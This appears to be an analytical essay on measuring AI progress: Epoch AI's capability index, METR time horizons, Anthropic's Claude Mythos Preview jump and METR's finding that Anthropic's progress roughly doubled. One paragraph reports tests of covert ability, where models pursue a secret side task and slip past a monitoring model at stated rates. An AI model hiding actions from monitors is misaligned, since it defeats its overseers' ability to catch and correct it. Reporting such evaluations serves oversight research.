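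| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | A rising pace, with p setting how fast it rises |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | A pace that rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbola | a + b ÷ (t₀ − t) | An infinite pace at date t₀ |

Epoch AI used the logarithm of the time horizon, so a straight line means a constant doubling time. An exponential curve on that scale means the doubling time keeps shrinking.

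A flexible curve always fits past data at least as well as a line does, since a quadratic, for example, becomes a line when c is zero. Epoch AI therefore judged the curves by how well they predicted data left out of the fit. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to the models released up to June 2024, measured the curve's errors on later models, added one more model to the fit, and repeated. Its main comparison used errors over the next six months.

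The result could still depend on which models count. Epoch AI tried four approaches:

- models that beat every earlier model when they came out
- the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind
- the best score available on each day
- the same daily record with a sloping line drawn between one record-breaker and the next

The last approach addresses changes in how often companies release models. More frequent releases add data points, which can look like faster progress even when ability is rising at the same rate. The main conclusions held under all four approaches. They apply to the industry as a whole, and individual companies may have sped up at different dates.

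### A jump and a steeper slope

On the ECI, the time horizon and the maths index, progress since 2023 has clearly been too fast to fit a single straight line. Two separate lines gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started above the old line and then improved about two to three times as fast as other models.

The change in slope eventually matters more than the initial jump. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a score was rising 8 points a year, and that reasoning models start 5 points above that trend and gain 20 points a year. They start about seven and a half months ahead of the old trend. A year later they are 17 points above it, or just over two years ahead, and after two years they are more than three and a half years ahead.

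WeirdML V2 showed no speed-up, and a single straight line predicted its scores best. Epoch AI suggests this is because companies haven't focused their reinforcement learning on the test's setting, in which a model gets only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. But WeirdML V2 has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real speed-up might not be detectable.

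The other three metrics rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Companies have worked hard to improve models in these areas, and automatic checking makes reinforcement learning much easier. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. The agreement between the three metrics is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between three independent measures would be.

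The cause of the speed-up is also hard to isolate. Within the same few months, companies began using more reinforcement learning, using more computation for each answer, and training models to write out their reasoning. The study gives much better evidence of when the speed-up happened than of how much each of these changes contributed.

The speed-up still appears when progress is plotted against raw training compute. According to the forum post *METR Time Horizons*, compute and time horizons had both been growing about three- to fourfold a year. Horizons then began growing about tenfold a year without compute costs rising any faster. The speed-up might disappear when progress is plotted against effective compute, depending on whether the analyst counts the gains from reinforcement learning as better algorithms.

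The size of the speed-up depends on which years are compared. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time of the horizon at about 210 days over the long run, 185 days for 2024, and 135 days for 2025 up to then. METR's latest figure, from November 2026, is 3.6 months. The table shows how long horizons would take to grow from one hour to a 40-hour working week at each of these rates.

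| Record | Doubling time | Growth a year | From 1 hour to 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run trend as of August 2025 | 210 days | 3.3-fold | 3.1 years |
| 2024 | 185 days | 3.9-fold | 2.7 years |
| 2025, to August | 135 days | 6.5-fold | 2.0 years |
| METR's November 2026 update | 3.6 months | 10-fold | 1.6 years |

Overseers who planned around the long-run trend would have expected nearly twice as much time as they have at the latest pace. On these figures, most of the change came after 2024, which fits a new rate of progress better than a single jump.

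### Why several accelerating curves fit

Two separate lines predicted best overall, but on any one metric several of the accelerating curves did about as well. Epoch AI tested this ranking by removing one data point at a time, or a block of days in the daily records, and checking whether another curve then predicted best. It concluded that progress had sped up but that it couldn't determine a precise growth rate from the data. The two-line curve also relies on hindsight, because a forecaster in early 2024 couldn't have fitted a line to models that didn't exist yet.

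An invented example shows why the curves are hard to tell apart. Suppose one horizon doubles every four months. Another takes four months to double the first time, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The second horizon completes its second doubling only 12 days earlier than the steady one. But its doubling times add up to 40 months, so it becomes infinite at that point, while the steady one has grown about a thousandfold.

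A lead of 12 days is far too small to detect. METR (2026) gives the error bars on a model's horizon as roughly a factor of two in each direction. That is one doubling, which takes four months in this example. The error bars for comparisons between models are a bit smaller, but still too large to detect a 12-day lead.

*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* shows the same problem in the real data. It fits four curves to METR's results, and all four match them about equally well. Here are the forecasts for when models would reach two 50% time horizons.

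| Curve for ability over time | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line (constant doubling time) | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| S-curve with a ceiling | Almost never | Almost never |

The author also tried a curve that becomes infinite on a fixed date. The estimated date hardly moved from the author's starting assumption because the data contained almost no information about it.

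Knowing what caused the speed-up would help more than another year of curve-fitting. *METR Time Horizons* expected progress to slow again in 2026 or 2027, because companies could expand reinforcement learning very quickly while it was a small part of their computing budgets, but not once it had become a large part. The argument is sensible, but METR's doubling time of 3.6 months in November 2026 does not show a slowdown yet. If AI's help with research is now speeding up progress, as Davidson's model predicts, the effect of reinforcement learning could fade without overall progress slowing.

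### Half the time or four times in five

A 50% success rate is too low for many uses, so METR also reports the length of tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. Both figures come from the same curve. In METR's formula, moving from 50% to 80% changes the left-hand side from 0 to ln 4, or about 1.39, which gives:

80% horizon = 50% horizon ÷ 2^(1.39 ÷ b)

The parameter b sets how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer. If b is the same for every model, the two horizons grow at the same rate, and choosing 80% just moves the whole line down. Their growth rates can differ only if b changes between models.

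Between o3 and GPT-5, two OpenAI models from 2025, the 50% horizon grew by about half, from 1 hour 32 minutes to 2 hours 17 minutes, while the 80% horizon grew by only a quarter, from 20 to 25 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). A commenter on *METR Time Horizons* saw a similar difference over a longer period. At 80%, horizons seemed to stagnate after GPT-4, rise quickly as companies expanded reinforcement learning, and return to their earlier slope after o3, which would make the quick rise a jump in level.

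The differences in b between models may be mostly measurement error. Nguyen and Fithian found that a version of METR's formula with one shared b predicted unseen results better than the original, which estimates b separately for each model. If the differences are mostly error, so is much of the apparent gap between the two trends.

The 80% figures are also less certain than the 50% ones. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR reported about 15 minutes. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* calculated 21 minutes for tasks of average difficulty for their length, but less than one minute for a task picked at random from those of a given length, because unusually hard tasks lower the success rate. Thomas Kwa of METR replied that METR's method is closer to the second definition because it includes all the tasks. A statistician who works with METR also used the second definition and got results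 about twice as high as METR's. He suspected the post's figures were so low because it treated guesses at human times like measured ones.

These disputes are mostly about how long the time horizons are, rather than how fast they grow. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results allowing for uncertainty in the human times, and found that the doubling time never moved by more than 10%. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Overseers can therefore trust the pace of the trend more than its level, but they need the level to judge whether a particular model can already carry out a dangerous task of a given length. The pace could still be biased if METR timed stronger engineers on the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check.

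### Longer tasks and judgement in METR's November update

By early 2026, METR's collection had few tasks left that the best models couldn't solve. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The collection had only 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. When a model solves most of the longest tasks, the results can't show how much longer a task it could handle.

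*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November, adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, and by March she had raised it to more than 100 hours. A working week falls between the two forecasts, but the tasks have changed since she made them.

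Cotra doubts the measure will stay meaningful for much longer tasks. Debugging a single fault for an hour is hard to split up, but a team can divide a year-long software project into pieces that each take a few weeks. If AI agents could do the same, agents that reliably managed 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of any size. Task difficulty would flatten out with length again, as Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes, and horizons could rise sharply with little change in the models. Cotra thinks this probably won't work completely, because dividing up a six-month project well might itself take two months.

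AI looks much less impressive in everyday work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons projected from the ECI with data on AI's performance inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the projections for the same models are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. For the best models on 1 September, the projection is 26.7 hours, while OpenAI's central estimate works out at about 12 minutes. Naam concludes that the famous charts mislead people about both how capable AI is and how fast it is improving.

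Naam is right about the level, at least for this kind of work. But his figure of 26.7 hours is a projection that METR never measured, and METR had already found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight. A large gap between two kinds of work doesn't show that one is improving more slowly. As evidence on the pace, Naam cites OpenAI's internal horizon, which grew much more slowly than projected between June and October. That would be a serious problem for the charts if it continued, but four months is barely enough time for one doubling at METR's rate.

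METR's own tests suggest that AI models are weak at judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff didn't consider any of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago. Two verbal grades aren't enough to calculate a growth rate, so it isn't yet known whether progress in judgement has sped up, slowed down or jumped. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

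Designing evaluations is also part of the overseers' work. If models keep improving quickly at writing code but remain poor at designing tests, AI will speed up model developers more than it speeds up the people who check their models.

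## Claude Mythos Preview: ahead of trend on one index, near it on another

Epoch AI could date the 2024 speed-up because it had two years of later models to compare. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but kept it from general release. The model stood well above the earlier trend line on the company's graph, but Anthropic had no later models to help it judge whether this was a one-off or the start of a steeper trend.

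### Five months ahead of Anthropic's own line

Anthropic scores its models on the AECI, its own version of Epoch AI's index. The AECI uses mostly internal benchmarks, so its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.7 (a system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks), Anthropic drew a straight line through the eight models that had advanced its frontier up to Opus 4.6. The line rose about 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview stood about 5.8 points above it:

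months ahead of trend = 12 × 5.8 ÷ 13.6 = 5.1

Measuring from the previous model gives the same answer. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an essay on the jump, uses Anthropic's graph to estimate scores of about 153 for Opus 4.6 and 161 for Mythos Preview. At 13.6 points a year, that eight-point gain would have taken seven months, but it took two, so the model was five months early.

Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, scored about 1.0 point above the same trend line. That is less than a month ahead of trend and within the error bars, so unlike Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7 was not clearly ahead. If Anthropic had not announced Mythos Preview, outsiders would have seen only Opus 4.7, and progress on the index would have seemed to continue in a straight line.

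The five-month lead is uncertain because few benchmarks are hard enough to measure a model this strong. In a later refit of the index, Anthropic put Mythos Preview at 158.9, with a 95% interval from 156.2 to 162.8. If the trend line stays where it was, an interval that wide means a lead of about three to nine months. Anthropic gets its intervals by refitting the index 100 times on random samples of its benchmarks. This covers only part of what it considers the greatest uncertainty, that the model might have scored lower or higher on a different reasonable choice of benchmarks.

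### How the breakpoint changes the headline

To check for acceleration, Anthropic split its record at a chosen model, the breakpoint, fitted a straight line to each side, and divided the later slope by the earlier one. It tried each of the three previous models as the breakpoint and got ratios between 1.86 and 4.3. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives the slopes for two of these breakpoints.

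| Breakpoint | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

If the break is at Opus 4.5, the later stretch lasts about four and a half months. Roughly 3 points came in the first two and a half months, at the ordinary pace, and 8 came in the last two. The average over the whole stretch is about 30 points a year, close to the fitted 28.8. If the break is at Opus 4.6, the later stretch is only the two months that contain the jump.

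The ratio would have been even larger, with the same Mythos Preview, if Anthropic had released an on-trend model a week earlier. Placing the break at that hypothetical model would give a gain of 6 points in a week, or over 300 a year, and the reported speed-up would have been twentyfold.

A slope measured over two months is also very sensitive to errors in the score and to the announcement date. Eight points in two months is 48 points a year, but a true gain of 5 points would make it 30, and a gain of 11 would make it 66. Over two years, the same three-point error would move the slope by only 1.5 points a year. Announcing the same model a month later would have cut the rate from 48 to 32, and announcing it a month earlier would have doubled it to 96. With the break at Opus 4.6, the later line has at most two models on it. A straight line fits any two points perfectly, so we can't tell from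 these data whether progress was linear.

The essay's title comes from the larger ratio, since 4.28 times two months is 8.6 months. But the 8 points on the graph equal only about six months of progress at the earlier rate, and the author wonders whether the reading was slightly off. The essay also calculates that if the time horizon doubled every month from then on, by the end of 2026 models would be finishing tasks that take a person more than five working years. The author thought this unlikely. METR's time-horizon figure in November was about one working week.

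### The public index and the industry's trend

When Todd reviewed the evidence, Epoch AI had not published an official ECI score for Mythos Preview. Ramez Naam had converted Anthropic's scores to the public scale and gotten about 161, close to that scale's trend.

People disputed the conversion on two grounds. According to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, Naam used Claude Opus for the conversion, and the result for the older Claude 3 Opus doesn't match its public score, although most others do. Todd had also heard that Anthropic set its scale wrongly. The public index fixes the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130, but Anthropic had supposedly used the updated version, which made its scores too high.

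Pinning a stronger model to 130 would lower the other scores if that were the only fixed point. But the public scale also fixes GPT-5 at 150. If both points are in use, a stronger model at the bottom means that the same 20 points cover a smaller range of ability, which raises scores above 150. For example, if the updated Sonnet were 3 points better than the original (an invented gap), each point on the original scale would become 20 ÷ 17, or about 1.18 points, and a model that should score 160 would score 161.8. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic names the original June 2024 Sonnet as its anchor, so either the complaint was mistaken or Anthropic had fixed the problem by then.

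An error of this kind can't change whether Mythos Preview was ahead of Anthropic's earlier models, though. The stretch would increase its lead from 5.8 points to 6.8 and the yearly slope from 13.6 points to 16.0, so the lead would still be 5.1 months. Any conversion that only shifts and stretches the scale would also leave the lead in months unchanged.

The model probably looks ahead of trend on one index and near it on the other because the first compares it with Anthropic's earlier models and the second with the whole industry's. Todd first guessed that Anthropic's index contained more coding and Epoch AI's more mathematics. A commenter replied that both charts used the same scores from Anthropic, which Naam had converted so that he could compare the model with those of OpenAI and Google. Todd also notes that Anthropic had been lagging on the public index, so it may have caught up. If its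 models had been five months behind the industry's best, a model five months ahead of Anthropic's trend would be on the industry's trend. The comparison with Anthropic's trend is useful for deciding how closely to watch Anthropic, and the comparison with the industry's is useful for estimating when any company will reach a given level.

### Time horizons, hacking and secret tasks

METR's time horizon should have been a more independent check, but Claude Mythos Preview reached the upper limit of what METR's tasks could measure. METR estimated the model's 50% horizon at 16 hours or more, compared with about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 two months earlier. If horizons double every four months, a model exactly on trend would have reached about 17 hours, so it would also have scored 16 hours or more.

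A remarkable model would have scored the same. Todd used the close relationship between AECI scores and horizons to predict a horizon of about 40 hours, which would be five months ahead of trend. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimated 87 hours, which would be more than nine months ahead. METR's result is compatible with all three figures.

Hacking tests give a mixed picture. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* combined about fifteen of them into a separate index, and found a major advance in building exploits, the programs that take advantage of a security flaw. *How good is Mythos?* considers some of the evidence on hacking compatible either with a model that is on trend or with one several months ahead. The choice of test matters here too. Anthropic reports these results with safeguards off:

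| Test | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: known flaws reproduced from a description | 73.1% | 78.8% | 83.1% |
| ExploitBench: steps towards a working exploit, out of 16 | 3.7 | 5.5 | 9.9 |

Mythos Preview looks like the next step after Opus 4.8 on CyberGym, but it nearly doubles Opus 4.8's score on ExploitBench. CyberGym scores have less room to rise, which may hide some of the difference.

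For anyone worried about deceptive alignment, the most relevant metric is the ability to act covertly. Anthropic tests this by giving a model a secret side task and counting how often it succeeds without a monitoring model noticing. Opus 4.8 did far worse than Mythos Preview, and Opus 5 also did worse despite its higher AECI score. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1, the third Mythos model, as the first to beat Mythos Preview on any of its tests of covert ability, and it did so only on some. Mythos Preview got past a monitor based on Opus 4.6 up to 15% of the time, while Mythos 5.1 got past a stronger monitor 22% of the time without reasoning first and 13.9% of the time with it. General ability therefore kept rising for months while covert ability stayed below its April peak. An overseer who used the AECI to estimate how well models could hide would have underestimated Mythos Preview and overestimated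 Opus 5.

### What is known about the compute

Mythos Preview could be exactly on trend when plotted against compute instead of time, even without an enormous training run. *From AGI to ASI* estimates that effective compute grows tenfold a year across the industry. If Anthropic's normally grows at that rate, a tenfold increase corresponds to 13.6 AECI points, and the 8-point gain over Opus 4.6 would require slightly less than four times as much effective compute (10^(8 ÷ 13.6)). A model with five times as many parameters, trained on the same data, would use about five times the compute. That alone predicts a gain of 9.5 points, so if Mythos Preview were such a model, it would be slightly below trend.

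The figure of five comes from Todd's observation that Mythos costs about five times as much as Anthropic's earlier models, which suggests it is about five times larger. This is weak evidence, because price also depends on how scarce chips are and what customers will pay. A leak also described a new tier of models larger than Opus. There is little other evidence. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* found no reliable compute estimates for recent models, and *Behold Mythos!* notes that Anthropic has not disclosed the size, design or training methods of the model's successor, Mythos 5.

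A large training run isn't necessarily above trend. According to the essay, 10²⁷ calculations, a figure under discussion for Mythos Preview, is roughly what Epoch AI's long-run trend would predict for a frontier model by then. But that trend covers the whole industry, so the run could still have been unusually large for Anthropic.

Users speculated that Anthropic had made Claude worse to free chips for Mythos. Anthropic denied this, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026). Even if true, the rumour would not have shown how much compute went into training, because it was about the chips that serve customers.

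Opus 4.7 is better evidence. It falls on the old trend line, which the blogger Zvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, takes as a sign that Mythos Preview was ahead because it was larger. If Anthropic had found a way to improve all its models, Opus 4.7 would probably have benefited too. But the two models came out so close together that the improvement may have arrived too late for the smaller one.

Anthropic attributes the above-trend result to human research. It interviewed the people involved and concluded that they had made the advances it could identify without significant help from AI. It also says this is the evidence it can least support publicly, because the details are sensitive. Research and scale could both have contributed, since a new method may make a larger model worth training.

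Todd thinks the two most plausible explanations are a fluke and an unusually large training run. A large run produces a model earlier than it would otherwise have arrived, but a company can't keep multiplying its compute at that rate. If a large run explains the lead, the lead should stop growing.

### What later models showed

Anthropic has since published AECI scores for several newer models. It refits the whole index each time, which moves every score a little, so only scores in the same column are comparable.

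| Model | Opus 4.8 card | Mythos 5 card | Opus 5 card | Mythos 5.1 card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 154.1 | – | – | – |
| Opus 4.8 | 155.5 | – | – | – |
| Mythos Preview | 158.3 | 158.9 | – | – |
| Mythos 5 | – | 161.3 | 161.3 | 159.5 |
| Opus 5 | – | – | 162.1 | 160.7 |
| Mythos 5.1 | – | – | – | 162.0 |

Mythos 5 followed Mythos Preview by about two months and is the first real test of whether scores jumped once or began rising faster. Starting from Mythos Preview's 158.9, two months at the old rate of 13.6 points a year would give 161.2. The slope from the Opus 4.5 breakpoint would give 163.7, and the one from the Opus 4.6 breakpoint would give 170.1. Mythos 5 scored 161.3, almost exactly what we would expect from a one-time jump followed by growth at the old rate. Its 95% interval, 157.3 to 165.4, excludes the projection from the Opus 4.6 breakpoint but not the one from the Opus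 4.5 breakpoint.

METR tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved before, and METR again couldn't find the upper limit of the model's abilities. METR described the results as consistent with a roughly on-trend advance.

Opus 5 was the first Opus model to score above the old line, so the smaller class seems to have made the same jump a few months after the Mythos models. Anthropic called the picture "not conclusive" at that point. If size alone had put the Mythos models ahead, a model from the smaller class should not have caught up so quickly, unless Anthropic had also made Opus larger. Anthropic may instead have applied to Opus what it learned from building Mythos.

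Mythos 5.1 came at least two months after Mythos 5 and scored 2.5 points higher. At 28.8 points a year, two months alone would have added 4.8 points. Anthropic concluded that the jump was "a one-time event that shifted the entire trend line upward". *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, an outside review of the system card, also places Mythos 5.1 on the trend that began with Mythos Preview. The interval for Mythos 5.1 is wide, from 158.2 to 169.0, but the successive scores fit the old slope much better than either of the steeper ones.

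However, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 are "on trend" only relative to a line that Anthropic moved up after April. Both are still well above the original line. If a company had a jump like this every year and moved the line up each time, each new model would look on trend even as the average pace rose. One jump of 5.8 points in a year raises that year's gain from 13.6 points to 19.4, or 1.4 times the old pace. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, which is more than a single jump of this size can explain.

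## METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress doubled in speed

The scores Anthropic published supported its view that Mythos Preview was a one-time jump. METR also saw scores for newer models that Anthropic had not released, and these pointed to a lasting speed-up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributes most of the current speed-up to AI's help with research.

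### What METR saw and what it could publish

METR worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. Its staff interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment. It had much closer access than in September, when it spent ten working days testing Claude Opus 5.5 from outside on five tasks (METR, 2026).

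METR didn't try the unreleased models, but *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that METR learned when each one became available to most Anthropic employees. METR could use those dates to put the unreleased models on the same timeline as the released ones. A Chinese news report, 新智元's *Anthropic最强Model 4首次曝光！RSI狂飙2倍速* (2026), gives some of the AECI scores. The strongest unreleased model, Model 4, finished training in September or October and scored 178.6, compared with 174.5 for Opus 5.5 and 172.5 for Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5.1's system card gave its score as 162.0, so METR's list evidently uses a different fit of the index.

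Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said it did this to protect information that could speed up other developers. Bot Mutiny reports that the redactions cover key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but outsiders can't check the analysis behind that finding.

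The table shows the main figures that METR could publish.

| Estimate | Recent pace compared with the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8 |
| AECI, other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

Most of the team, but not all, agreed with the overall judgement, which applies only to well-specified tasks. The interval in the second row covers uncertainty in each model's score but not in the choice of models or the assumptions behind the index. The interval in the third row is wider partly because METR varied its assumption about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. This is the ECI's old problem of distances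 that depend on a formula, and here the estimate ranges from almost no acceleration to nearly a tripling depending on the assumption.

METR estimates that Anthropic's pace of progress doubled in about October 2025, compared with the previous nineteen months. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but by November 2025 Anthropic was already on the faster trend.

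METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although staff described early signs of this.

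On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a doubling is 2^0.8, or about 1.7. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reach the same figure for AI's contribution in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. The chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November was below 4% in even their most aggressive forecast from less than three months earlier. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the result also surprised Ryan Greenblatt, a METR researcher who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

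### How much faster researchers would have to be

For progress to go twice as fast, research must speed up by much more than a factor of two. AI helps researchers improve algorithms, but better algorithms are only one part of effective compute. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works back through these steps to estimate how much faster researchers must now be working. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

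On a logarithmic scale, the growth of effective compute is the growth of training compute plus the growth from better algorithms. Let c be the number of tenfold steps that training compute normally gains in a year, and a the number that algorithms gain. The normal pace is c + a. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to supply the whole increase:

speed-up needed in algorithms = (2(c + a) − c) ÷ a = 2 + c ÷ a

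Suppose effective compute normally grows tenfold a year, with training compute and algorithms contributing equally, about 3.2-fold each. Doubling the pace means growing 100-fold a year. Training compute still supplies 3.2-fold, so algorithms have to supply about 32-fold. Algorithms would normally take three years to improve that much, so they must improve three times as fast.

Cotra's range of 2.5 to 3 times implies that algorithms normally supply between half and two thirds of the growth. Other published estimates give similar results. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates 4.5-fold growth for compute and threefold growth for algorithms, which gives 3.4 times. *The Closing Window* has a wide range for algorithmic growth, which gives 2.4 to 3.5 times when combined with fivefold growth in compute.

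Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and compute for experiments matter equally:

pace of algorithmic progress = √(labour × compute for experiments)

If compute for experiments stays on its old path, algorithms can improve three times as fast only if researchers get nine times as much done. Cotra widens her range for algorithms to 2 to 3 times, because both the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain. That range requires researchers to get 4 to 9 times as much done. She adds that faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI has to help more and more to maintain the new pace. Her rough estimate is that AI currently makes researchers ten times as productive.

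A tenfold speed-up is more than a company would get from having ten times as many researchers, because they would get in one another's way. Cotra compares the speed-up to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside.

The estimate depends heavily on the assumptions about experiments. The table shows how much labour would have to speed up under each assumption, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

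| Assumption about research | Algorithms 2.5 times as fast | Algorithms 3 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Labour and compute matter equally | 6.3 | 9 |
| Labour matters slightly more (exponent 0.55) | 5.3 | 7.4 |
| Compute matters much more (labour exponent 0.3) | 21 | 39 |
| They matter equally, and compute for experiments rises as much as labour | 2.5 | 3 |

The last row resembles an objection in Tadepalli (2026), *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but experiments also use compute. If AI made its researchers faster, Anthropic would have a strong reason to increase their experiment compute proportionally. Tadepalli calculates that accounting for this would bring AI's share of the acceleration below 50%. He uses Greenblatt's equation, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. As a rough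 check, if both inputs rise by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%.

Some of this disagreement is about how to classify the added compute, because Anthropic would have added it in response to AI's help. But the disagreement also affects what would slow progress down. Tadepalli concludes that his result supports rules restricting the compute that companies use for research, which would do less if faster labour explained nearly all of the speedup.

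Anthropic's staff give a figure close to Cotra's. In informal Slack polls answered with emoji, they estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average. METR treats this as very loose evidence, so the staff figure adds little support for Cotra's. METR had already criticised the sample size and framing of a staff survey in its review of Anthropic's February risk report, where it also pointed to its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

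The arithmetic is more consistent with Todd's estimate that making researchers 1.6 times as productive makes AI progress about 1.2 times as fast. The square root of 1.6 is 1.26, so algorithms would improve 26% faster. If better algorithms account for half to two thirds of the growth, overall progress would be 13% to 18% faster.

This kind of doubling doubles the slope against calendar time. It also doubles the slope against raw training compute, because the same increase in compute now brings twice the gain. As with the invented score at the start, it may not show up on a graph against effective compute, because each tenfold increase in effective compute can still add the same number of points.

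Outsiders can't draw the graph against effective compute, because Anthropic redacted METR's estimates of algorithmic progress. Inferring those estimates from AECI scores would be circular. Calendar time matters more to overseers, because a doubled pace halves the time they have to respond.

### One doubling at each company

Anthropic's progress can double in speed without the whole industry's doing so. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread that began in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist breaks the public ECI down by company and finds that the industry's 2024 speed-up was mostly OpenAI's. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast and took the lead, so for a while the industry's trend was nearly the same as OpenAI's. Anthropic's models didn't speed up in 2024. Their pace roughly doubled in late 2025, and nostalgebraist finds that the public scores show this even without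 unreleased models.

An invented example shows why these two doublings don't multiply. Suppose OpenAI's best score rises 8 points a year until 2024, then 16. Anthropic's rises 9 points a year until late 2025, then 18, and Anthropic catches up and takes the lead. The leading company's pace goes from 8 to 16 to 18 points a year. Anthropic has doubled its own pace, but the industry is moving only about 13% faster than when OpenAI led, and a little over twice as fast as at the start, rather than four times as fast.

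This would help explain why METR's estimate falls to 1.4 times when it includes models from all developers, since the earlier part of that record already contains OpenAI's speed-up. METR offers two other explanations, that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

Nostalgebraist also questions whether coding agents caused Anthropic's speed-up. They weren't good enough to cause the 2024 speed-up, which people usually attribute to large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning. If Anthropic's progress sped up in the same way a year later, the company may simply have been slower to adopt the same method.

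METR's account is compatible with this, because it already gives factors other than AI a large role in late 2025. The disagreement is mainly about what has kept progress fast since then. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) thinks reinforcement learning's share of training compute is now very high and may be impossible to double again. If so, and if reinforcement learning explains the fast progress, Anthropic's progress should slow unless something else drives it.

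OpenAI's progress offers another test of whether AI help doubled Anthropic's pace. OpenAI researchers at the 90th percentile of AI use were using about $7,500 worth of AI output a day by mid-August, twice as much as five weeks earlier, according to dprkay's reading of a company graph. If this kind of help has doubled Anthropic's pace, OpenAI should speed up a second time, but nostalgebraist sees only one break in its record so far. This is only weak evidence against METR's attribution, because the public index leaves out OpenAI's unreleased models and new help takes months to show up in finished models.

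### A jump with a smaller change of slope

METR's estimate puts a single bend in Anthropic's rate of progress, in October 2025. dprkay redrew METR's graph for different groups of models and found that a jump at Mythos Preview, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, also fits quite well. Allowing ten weeks for Anthropic's researchers to benefit from the new model raises the slope to 1.69 times the earlier one. On this reading, Anthropic gained a few months of progress at once in April, and its lasting speedup is closer to two thirds than to a doubling.

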